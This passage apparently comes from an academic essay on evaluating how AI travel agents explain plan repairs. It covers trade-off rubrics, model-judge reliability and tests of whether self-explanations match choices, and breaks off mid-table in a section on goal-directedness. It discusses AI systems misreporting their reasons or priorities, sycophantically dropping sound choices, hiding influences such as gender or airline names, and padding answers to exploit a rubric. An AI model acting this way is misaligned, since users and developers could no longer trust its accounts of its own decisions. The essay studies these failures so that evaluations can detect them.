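Suppose the airline also offers revision W, which keeps as many bookings as X and matches Y on price and arrival time. W dominates both X and Y. The only correct explanation for choosing W is that it is best on every count. A system can say that without weighing anything, so this task cannot test trade-off explanation. A hard limit can also remove the trade-off. If only X and Y are on offer and the request caps the extra cost at 100 euros, X becomes infeasible and Y is the only plan left. Evaluators who add a spending limit so that a system may reasonably give up should check that the limit hasn't removed the trade-off.

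With three revisions, a person can check this by eye. For a larger task, a solver can find the best achievable value of each objective separately, then look for one feasible plan that reaches all of them. If such a plan exists, the task has no trade-off. In the itinerary, the best values are nine bookings, 20 euros and Sunday at 22:00, and only W would reach all three.

A few tasks with a dominant plan are still useful as controls, because a system that chose the dominant plan, W, and claims to have "balanced cost against convenience" is describing a sacrifice it didn't make.

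### Producing the explanation from the plan

Planning researchers have written programs that generate trade-off explanations, and these programs give a clear picture of what a complete one contains. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, use a robot that crosses a building. It should be quick, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The researchers model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action can have several results with known probabilities. The planner minimises a weighted sum of expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the weights express how much each one matters. The explanation takes four steps:

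1. Compute the value of every objective for the chosen plan, such as ten minutes and 0.8 expected collisions.
2. For each objective, look for a Pareto-optimal plan that improves it. The program solves the planning problem again with the added requirement that this objective reach a better value.
3. State what the alternative would gain and lose. It might be five minutes shorter, for example, but have 0.4 more expected collisions.
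4. State the preference, which is that the gain was not worth the loss.

If no plan improves an objective, the explanation says that its value is already the best possible.

When applied to X, the procedure finds Y whether it searches for a cheaper plan or an earlier arrival, and no revision keeps more than nine bookings. One comparison, between X and Y, is therefore enough.

If the program accepts any improvement in step 2, however small, it may return a plan that saves two euros and has no other difference a traveller would notice. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest asking for a larger improvement but treating it as a target, so that the program can still return a plan that falls a little short.

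They tested the explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded seven for invalid answers. Each participant received a price list that represented a user's preferences, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to say whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. The plan was the best in half of the scenarios. The 49 people in the control group saw the plan with its time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw the explanation, which included one to three alternatives.

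Across 297 answers, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The researchers also say participants were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect. For a typical participant and question, their regression implies that the chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the plan was the best one, and from about 44% to 75% when it was not. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

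This is good evidence that an accurate account of the alternatives helps people judge a plan. It is weaker evidence about wording, because the control group saw no alternatives and the figures alone may have produced the gain. It also doesn't show how well an AI system can explain itself, because the program filled a template with the planner's own figures and weights, which an LLM writing freely could misreport.

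### Answering "why A rather than B?"

A traveller may want to ask about an alternative of her own. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched three plans. About 90% of the questions were about why a plan did A rather than B. To answer, their program adds B to the planning problem as a constraint, solves the problem again, and shows the two plans side by side. If the traveller asks why plan X doesn't arrive on Sunday, the program adds "arrive by Sunday midnight" and gets plan Y.

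In their tests, the planner failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained problems in the time allowed, so a failed search for B does not show that B is impossible. Some of the constrained plans were better than the originals. The right answer to "why not B?" is therefore sometimes that B would have been better, and a rubric should give a system full marks for saying so.

Forcing B into a plan can also produce an alternative in which B serves no purpose. In a warehouse example from *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019), a user asks why a robot leaves a shelf without picking up the pallet there. The program makes the robot pick it up, and the plan's duration rises from 20.003 to 23.504. But in the new plan the robot puts the pallet straight back down and another robot delivers it, so the comparison only measures how much time a pointless action adds.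 Similarly, a planner told to include a train ticket could buy one and then fly anyway, which would make the train look expensive. The evaluator has to check that B helps achieve the goal in the alternative plan.

### How to ask

The evaluator can ask for the explanation before or after the system acts. Asking before may change the choice, because a system that has to compare options may notice one it would have missed. The repair score then measures how well the system repairs a plan when prompted to compare options. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the repair, but the system can look for reasons that favour what it has already booked. It also needs access to the details of the option it rejected, because otherwise a wrong figure may only show that it no longer had them. An evaluator can randomly assign runs to an early request, a late request or no request, and compare the repair scores.

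The wording of the question matters too. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations that answer "why?" from those that answer "why not?" or "what if?". "Why did you choose X?" is a "why?" question, so "because it arrives before the meeting" is a fair answer. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. A system that explains the wrong contrast may have misread the question rather than missed the trade-off.

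Asking "why X rather than Y?" removes the ambiguity but gives the system a feasible alternative that it would otherwise have had to find. It may also suggest that the evaluator prefers Y, and a system that tends to agree with its user may abandon a sound choice. One solution is to ask the open question first, score the answer, and then name an alternative. In some runs, the named alternative should be worse than the system's choice by the traveller's own priorities, so that backing down is a mistake.

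Finally, the evaluator can ask for prose or for numbers. Let b be the value in euros of keeping one booking and h the value of arriving an hour earlier. Choosing X over Y makes sense if

5b > 160 + 10h

If a system chooses X and reports b = 40 and h = 2, its weights fit its choice, since 200 is more than 180. If it reports b = 40 and h = 10, its weights favour Y, which contradicts its choice. A prose explanation such as "I gave priority to stability" would hide that contradiction. But many pairs of weights fit the choice of X, and a system could work backwards from X to find one. Weights also misdescribe a traveller with an absolute rule, such as never changing the hotel.

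Another option is to infer the weights from a series of choices. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, did this for 80 people who had compared AI responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Using at most four earlier choices per person, they found weights that fitted the choices of 78 people. The weights then settled 110 comparisons in which neither response dominated. The person had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the weights favoured the other response in 16. A few choices therefore give only a rough idea of a person's priorities, and a mismatch on one further trip is weak evidence that a system's explanation was false.

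### Four marks

Suppose the traveller says in her request that she would pay up to 50 euros to avoid changing a booking, and that any arrival before 09:00 is equally good. Three systems choose X and explain the choice as follows.

According to the first explanation, X keeps five more bookings than Y for an extra 160 euros, which is worthwhile at 50 euros a booking, and arrives ten hours later, which doesn't matter to this traveller.

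The second makes the same comparison in more polished prose but puts the extra cost at 60 euros, or 12 euros for each additional booking kept, when the real figure is 32 euros per booking. This traveller should still choose X, but one who would pay only 20 euros per booking would approve X by mistake.

The third explanation is correct that X costs 170 euros more than Z and arrives three hours earlier, in time for the meeting. But Z doesn't meet the traveller's request, so the comparison only explains why the system rejected an unusable plan. It leaves out Y, which the traveller might have preferred.

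A rubric with separate marks keeps these faults apart:

| Mark | What earns it | Correct answer | Wrong cost | Comparison with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | Every stated difference matches the plans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feasible alternative | The rejected plan meets the request and is Pareto-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness | The answer covers every objective on which the choice and a real alternative differ, including the losses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
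| Stated priority | The answer says why the gains outweigh the losses, and the reason fits the request and the choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the marks would give totals of 4, 3 and 1, so the answer with the wrong cost would score nearly as high as the correct one. A false price may be the worst fault for a system that spends someone else's money, so an evaluator might fail any answer that doesn't earn the first mark.

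The second mark requires a Pareto-optimal alternative because a system could otherwise compare X with a feasible but bad plan, such as one that keeps four bookings and costs 300 euros. X would then seem to involve hardly any sacrifice.

The fourth mark depends on the request. Pan and colleagues treat a winner as justified only if it wins under every weighting that the instructions permit. If the traveller says that a kept booking is worth at least 40 euros and arrival time doesn't matter, X beats Y by at least 40 euros (5 × 40 − 160), so the request is enough to justify X. If she says only that a booking is worth between 20 and 60 euros, the result ranges from 60 euros in favour of Y to 140 in favour of X. The system can then defend either choice, but only by adding a premise of its own, which it should disclose in its explanation.

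Models often leave that premise out. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of short answers to simple problems, in which each answer was better on some criteria, without saying how to weigh the criteria. In 400 presentations, the model named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of them it stated no priority that would justify the verdict. When instructed to name a winner only if one answer dominated, it named none. The model was grading text rather than explaining a plan, but the result suggests that evaluators who want a stated priority should ask for one explicitly in at least one condition of the test.

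### How far to trust the graders

The same habit is a problem when a model grades the explanations. If one explanation has better figures and another a clearer priority, a judge asked which is better has to weigh one mark against the other. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models exact scores on five criteria and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Three models tested separately with step-by-step reasoning switched on did so only twice in 9,720 judgements. It is better still to have the judge award each mark and a program do any combining.

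Errors in the individual marks are harder to fix. In 23 pairs of responses, four human raters all agreed on which response was better on each criterion, and each response was better on at least one. GPT-6.1-sol was told to pick a winner only if one response dominated. By the human ratings it should never have picked one, but it did in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which differed from the human ones.

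Human graders also differ from one another. Pan and colleagues compared each rater's overall preference with verdicts calculated from scores on the criteria. Verdicts based on the average of three other raters' scores conflicted with the rater's preference in 28.8% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 0.6% for verdicts based on the rater's own scores.

Model judges agree better with the reference standard when the question has a checkable answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference between chatbot replies, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70,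 and the 85% figure leaves out ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same model's kappa was 0.88. Two other judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave very repeatable verdicts while strongly favouring one position in the pair. Detecting this bias requires swapping the order of the answers, not just repeating the judgement.

Giving graders the right answer helps them score consistently. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked answers to legal questions against the official answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A model judge agreed with the human marks 88.3% of the time. Most of its errors were too strict. Out of all the answers, it rejected 10.8% that people had accepted and accepted 0.9% that they had rejected. Agreement also varies between criteria. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 cases and found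 a correlation of 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict but 0.45 for the consistency of the facts.

These results come from law and general chat, so they are only a guide to trade-off explanations. Still, they support having a program check the figures and the alternative's feasibility against the plans, and having a person or model judge whether the stated priority makes sense.

### Length and fluency

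Judges differ in whether they grade longer answers higher. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used a single rubric and answers of naturally varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested expanded answers and found that three judges favoured them (+0.24 to +0.44 on its bias measure), Claude favoured the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, every judge usually preferred the complete one. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular judge, and a rubric that rewards completeness should specify which facts count so that padding earns no credit.

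The evidence on human readers is more about confidence and reliance than about scoring. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in confidence between people who saw explanations and people who did not (p = .652).

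Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for the rubric for the same reason. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, ten people who saw highlighted comparisons of plans gave a median satisfaction of 4 out of 5, while ten who saw the same kind of plans without highlighting gave a median of 3. The study did not test whether the first group understood the plans better. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) measured both opinion and performance for an LLM interface that explains plans. People's opinions improved significantly, but they showed only a trend towards finding an acceptable plan in fewer steps.

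The evaluator can test the graders by writing short, padded and clumsy versions of each of the three answers about the itinerary and mixing them with the real explanations. A reliable grader gives every version of an answer the same marks and always catches the wrong cost. If padding or polish raises the marks, the explanation scores partly measure how the answer is written.

### An explainer who did not choose

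Even a perfect score for an explanation does not show that the system that wrote it also made the choice. In the work of Sukkerd and colleagues, a planner selects the route and a template supplies the sentences. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) uses an LLM to explain degree plans recommended to students, but the LLM does not choose the plans. A solver works out why an alternative would be worse, and the LLM puts the reasons into prose. These explanations were more complete and more readable than those the LLM wrote without the solver's reasons.

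Readers may not be able to tell an account of how a model reached its answer from a justification written afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several kinds of explanation, including the reasoning text a model produces before answering and arguments for the answer generated independently afterwards. People rated the independent arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the reasoning text the least helpful, with 56.5% of responses calling the reasoning text helpful.

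An evaluator can measure how much of the score a model could earn without taking part in the repair. A second model receives the request, the feasible revisions and the system's choice of X, then writes its own explanation for the same graders. If it earns the same four marks, the original score is evidence only that the system can describe its options accurately. If the original system does better, the evaluator should first check whether that system had more information, such as a remark by the traveller that the second model was not given.

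## Checking whether the explanation matches the choice

A system can get full marks on the trade-off rubric and still misstate why it chose X. The cause of the choice is inside the model, so the evaluator has to infer it from how the system behaves when the options change.

### Plausible, true and faithful

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish how convincing an explanation appears, which they call plausibility, from its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects how the model reached its decision. A trade-off explanation has a further property, which is whether it describes the options correctly. Three invented systems that all choose X show how these can come apart:

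| How the system chose X | Its explanation | Plausible | True of the options | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took the first feasible revision on the list | "Five more bookings were worth an extra 160 euros" | Yes | Yes | No |
| It compared X with Y but misread the extra cost as 60 euros | "Five more bookings were worth an extra 60 euros" | Yes | No | Yes |
| It took the first feasible revision on the list | "X was first on the list" | No | Yes | Yes |

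A grader who had only the plans and the request would give the first explanation full marks. But that explanation would mislead the traveller about the next trip, when the first revision on the list might be the most expensive. The second explanation is wrong about the price, but it reveals the mistake behind the choice, so the traveller can correct it.

### Recovering the weights behind the choices

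To test faithfulness, an evaluator can compare the priorities that a system reports with those that its choices imply. For the travel task, this takes six steps:

1. Write many pairs of feasible revisions that differ in cost, arrival time and bookings kept, so that neither revision is better on all three.
2. Give the system each pair in a fresh session and record which revision it books.
3. Fit the weights that best account for these choices.
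4. In other sessions, where the system can't see its earlier choices, ask how heavily it weighs each attribute.
5. Compare the two sets of weights.
6. Use each set to predict the system's choices between new pairs.

Researchers usually do the fitting with logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₁(c_A − c_B) + β₂(t_A − t_B) + β₃(k_A − k_B)

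Here c, t and k are the scores for cost, arrival time and bookings kept, each running from 0 for the worst value in the test to 1 for the best. If all three coefficients are positive, dividing each by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. The question in step 4 should state the range of each attribute, because the meaning of "cost matters most" depends on whether prices differ by 30 euros or 600.

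Suppose the choices imply weights of 0.60 for cost, 0.30 for arrival and 0.10 for bookings kept, while the system reports 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. By its own account, arrival matters most. The evaluator now offers two new revisions:

| | Cost | Arrival | Bookings kept | Total with implied weights | Total with reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Option B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.665 |

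The implied weights predict that the system will book A, while the reported weights predict B. If it books A, and in most similar cases also makes the choice the implied weights predict, its report misdescribes how it chooses.

The evaluator has to look deliberately for pairs of revisions on which the reported and implied weights disagree. If the differences between revisions are random and about equally large on each attribute, the weights disagree on only about 15% of pairs. A system could therefore misreport its main priority and still give a report that agrees with the implied weights on most of its bookings.

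Correlations can understate a mismatch just as much. The two sets of weights above have a correlation of 0.50, although the largest weight is on a different attribute in each. With only three attributes, a correlation is a very rough measure, so the predictions in step 6 are the better test.

If neither set of weights predicts the new choices, the system may not be adding up weighted scores. It might instead reject every arrival after 08:30 and then choose the cheapest remaining revision. The evaluator can fit this rule to the choices and ask the system whether it used that rule.

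If the travel request states how much the traveller values each attribute, the system can repeat those priorities in its explanation without knowing what weights it used. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving the priorities out of the request. Alternatively, the evaluator can include them and compare the weights the traveller stated, the weights the system reports, and the weights its bookings imply. A system that reports the traveller's weights but books according to others will seem to have followed her priorities to anyone who reads only its explanations.

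### Models with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this method on models they had trained to have particular preferences. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as floor space and ceiling height. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples did not include the weights.

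Another 50 choices per character allowed the researchers to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned, which correlated .84 and .87 with the intended ones. In separate sessions, they asked each model to consider a pair of options on a character's behalf and report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from choices:

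| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the weights that the trained model had learned | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after further training on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |
| New characters, whose preferences nobody had taught, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

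Guessing can't explain the second row. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what people usually want didn't help. The near-zero correlations for the original models confirm this. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because those choices were not in the same session.

The design doesn't establish how the models produced their reports, and Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models looked inward. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to state matching weights without their looking inward. The reports are also not very precise, since a correlation of .54 accounts for only 29% (.54 squared) of the variation in the weights.

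The last two rows most closely resemble a test of a travel agent, because nobody has given that agent known preferences. Guessing is also hardest to rule out in these rows. When a model decides which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, common beliefs about cereal may shape both its choice and its report. Some of the improvement after training could also come from practice with the −100 to 100 scale.

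An evaluator can use two controls to measure how much guesswork contributes to the accuracy of the system's report. One model is given only the task and estimates the system's weights. Another is also given the full list of the system's choices and infers the weights from them. If the system's own report is no closer than these outside estimates to the weights implied by its choices, the evaluator has no evidence that the system has information about its choices that an outsider lacks.

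### Predicting new choices from the explanation

Most explanations don't contain numerical weights, but they can still help someone predict what a system will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure on this idea. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. The researchers then took similar cases from the same datasets, most of which differed in only one or two features. Five predictor models predicted how the original model would answer each new case, once without the original model's explanation and once with it.

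If a₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the measure is

gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Suppose the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. The gain is 10/30, or 33%, because the predictors' errors have fallen by a third. This is a net figure, so explanations that corrected 15 of the original 30 errors but caused five new ones would get the same score. A gain of 33% therefore does not mean that a third of the explanations were faithful.

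The models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average varied even more between subjects, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, so the figures are a poor guide to how faithful explanations of travel plans would be. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs also cannot score 100%. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, and the researchers estimate that its inconsistency limited it to 77.8%, so most of its shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

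Some explanations made predictions of a model's choices worse. Mayne and colleagues list figures for ten models, and in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women, it chose to swerve.

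The researchers also tested whether it mattered who wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Across five families, the models' own explanations produced average gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and the substitutes 28.0% to 33.2%. Self-explanation had a consistent but small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points. Part of this may come from a model's access to the reasoning it wrote before answering, although the Gemma 3 models, which write none, had an advantage too.

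An outsider's explanation thus provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A good predictive score is evidence that an explanation describes a pattern in the system's choices. To show that the system has special knowledge of that pattern, an evaluator would have to compare its explanation with an outsider's. Detecting a difference of two or three points would require many cases.

The method can be adapted to the itinerary. Suppose a system chooses X over Y and explains that it would pay up to 50 euros for each extra booking kept and is indifferent to arrival time. X keeps five more bookings, so the system should accept it at up to 250 euros more than Y. A predictor who has read the explanation would expect the system to keep choosing X if the price difference rose from 160 to 220 euros, and to switch to Y if it rose to 270. The evaluator can run both cases and see whether the explanation helped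 the predictor.

### Factors that the explanation leaves out

Fitting weights to cost, arrival and bookings will not reveal that a system favours a particular airline. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) describe a way to look for influences that an explanation leaves out. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

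To apply this more widely, the researchers had an LLM list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They measured how much each change shifted the tested model's answers, and how often the model's explanations implied that the concept influenced its answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it reaches 1 when explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

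| | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each set has only 30 questions, so these scores are too uncertain to rank the models. On the first set, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The individual cases are more useful. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

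For the travel task, the evaluator could swap the airline names on X and Y, or the order in which the two options appear, and keep all the figures the same. If the swap changes which option the system chooses, but its explanation mentions only bookings, the explanation omits something that affected the choice. The evaluator can then add that factor to the fitted model.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier test for omissions, which inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation didn't mention the word. However, a model can always pass this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The researchers therefore compare how often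 explanations mention words that changed the answer with how often they mention words that did not.

In a travel test, an AI would exploit the same loophole by listing every attribute of every flight. The rubric's mark for completeness makes this more likely, because it also rewards mentioning differences that had no influence on the choice. An explanation can be both complete and faithful if the AI states which differences didn't matter. To check faithfulness, the scorer should therefore record whether the AI claims that a factor mattered, not just whether it mentions the factor. For example, "Y arrives ten hours earlier, but I gave that no weight" mentions arrival time but denies that it influenced the choice.

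It is unclear whether more capable models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable ones did better on every measure they used. They caution that in these common-sense tasks, a capable model's real reason was probably one that people would accept. Mayne and colleagues found that scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a newer model is more faithful, especially when its real reason would displease the user.

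### Doubts about the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit the explanations that LLMs give of their own decisions. Many of these tests involve changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They raise three objections. First, an LLM can give different answers to the same input. Second, small changes of wording, even the removal of a comma, can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Third, removing part of an input may have no effect because the model falls back on what it learned in training, and an unnatural input may cause a refusal or other unusual behaviour.

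They also doubt that a model has access to the process that generates its outputs. The results of Plunkett and colleagues are some evidence of such access, because models reported weights that they had never seen written down. But a trained habit of giving matching reports would explain that result without it.

The opinion paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues reports no new experiments and does not discuss tests based on prediction. Its objections affect some methods more than others. Mayne and colleagues used real cases from their datasets, which avoids most unnatural inputs, and estimated the effect of inconsistent answers. The word-insertion tests are more open to the objections, even though Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of altered sentences that another model judged most natural.

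The third objection also supports both sides. If an explanation says that the flight's price determined the choice, but the system makes the same choice when all prices are hidden, the explanation is probably wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept this interpretation.

An evaluator can meet the first two objections by measuring how often the system's choice varies when nothing relevant has changed. To do this, the evaluator runs each pair of revisions several times unchanged, then several times with harmless rewording, such as "plane ticket" for "flight". Suppose the system switches between X and Y in 12% of these control runs. If it also switches in 12% of runs after a 50-euro price rise, the evaluator has no evidence that the price rise affected the choice. If it switches in 60%, the price clearly matters.

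Asking an AI system to explain its choice can change that choice, so the evaluator should fit the weights to choices made under the same instructions as the repair test.

### How well people report their reasons

Everyone accepts that people are agents, yet people can also be wrong about their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) write in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations of their behaviour were mostly inferences made afterwards.

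Experiments on choice blindness seemed to support this. In the first, published in 2005, people saw 15 pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive face in each. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes how, in three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the rejected face, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly on measures of language such as certainty and emotionality.

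More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a screen and swapped each person's choice eight times. The participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time, and identified others only afterwards, for a total of 92.1%. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs they had not objected to, as happens when people are surprised.

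Ten of the 41 never objected during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed. Eight said they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them, and most had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. The study used no card trick and gave people five seconds to look before they spoke, so it doesn't prove that the participants in 2005 had noticed. It does show that a person can give a false reason while knowing what she chose.

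An evaluator could try a similar swap on an AI system by letting it book X, altering the log to show that it booked Y, and asking why it chose Y. A fluent defence of Y would suggest that the explanation comes from reading the log. The comparison with people is imperfect, because a person remembers her choice, whereas for many systems the log is the only record. A reply that Y conflicts with how the system usually chooses would be a better sign of self-knowledge. The experiment by Grassi and colleagues suggests that the evaluator should also ask directly whether the log matches what the system would have booked, because a system that says nothing about the swap may just be going along with what it was given.

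People explain their choices much more accurately when researchers ask about weights, meaning how much each attribute mattered. Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report their weights. The correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. Decision scientists who had read a description of the home studies predicted an average of .44.

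The researchers also recruited observers, showed each one all the choices a single participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that participant's weights. The participants still did better, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. This rules out the possibility that they were only inferring the weights from their own choices, as any onlooker could. The second control suggested above for AI systems is based on this comparison.

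Plunkett and colleagues note that their best results, .74 and .75, approach the .80 found in people. The figures are not quite comparable, because the .80 is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures pool the attributes of all 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues analysed all their participants together, the relationship between reported and fitted weights was .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. By that measure, the models look as accurate as people, but only after being trained on correct reports, and the people had no such training.

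Only 40% of the participants chose by adding up weighted scores. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the method they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up weighted scores, and Morris and colleagues think this made people seem less self-aware than they are. An evaluator who assumes the same of an AI system could wrongly conclude that its explanations are unfaithful.

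### What an unfaithful explanation implies about agency

People seem to be able to misreport their reasons and still be agents. Those who defended photographs they had rejected had still looked at two pictures and picked the one they preferred. An AI system that repairs its plan and then gives the wrong reason is in a similar position. The false explanation lowers confidence in what the system says about itself, but it doesn't change how strong the evidence from the repair is.

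How much the false explanation matters depends on the evaluator's account of agency. In a test of functional agency, a false figure for the cost of Y is more damaging than a false statement of priorities, because a system can represent the outcomes of its actions well and still misreport its priorities. Boddy and Joseph look for stable preferences, so for them the weights implied by many choices are better evidence than the weights the system reports. If the implied weights stay the same from trip to trip, the system's preferences are stable, and any conflict with its explanations is a fault in the explanations.

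Anscombe's account is the most demanding here because it ties intentional action to the ability to say why one is acting. One wrong answer would not settle whether a system acts intentionally, any more than it would for a person. If a system's reports never predict its choices better than an outsider's guess, it may still have reasons, but the evaluator can't use its answers as evidence of what they are.

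An unfaithful explanation does count against some narrower claims. If the system says "I would pay up to 50 euros to keep a booking" and then pays 90, the traveller can't rely on such statements when deciding how much money to entrust to it. A developer who uses unfaithful explanations to find out what went wrong will fix the wrong thing. And if the system's choices depend on the airline's name, the evaluator has reason to doubt the repair score as evidence that the system was pursuing the traveller's goal.

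A faithful explanation does not prove agency either. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot planner is built so that its explanations match its choices, and the match will not persuade anyone who doubts that the planner is an agent.

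## Ruling out other reasons for a high or low score

If a system fails to get a traveller to a meeting after an airline cancels the flight, it may have lacked the skill to find another route, or had the skill and not used it. If the system succeeds, its scaffold may have repaired the plan, the scorer may have credited the wrong thing, or the system may have been lucky. An evaluator has to rule out other explanations before treating the score as evidence of agency.

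### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal." They measure a system against the best it could have done with its own abilities, not against a perfect score:

GD = (A − R) / (B − R)

A is the system's average score, R is the average score from choosing actions at random, and B is the best average score the system's abilities allow. A result of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the evaluator underestimated B.

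Take two invented systems that repair trips:

| | Actual score | Random score | Best possible score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler system | 60% | 10% | 90% | 50/80 = 0.625 |
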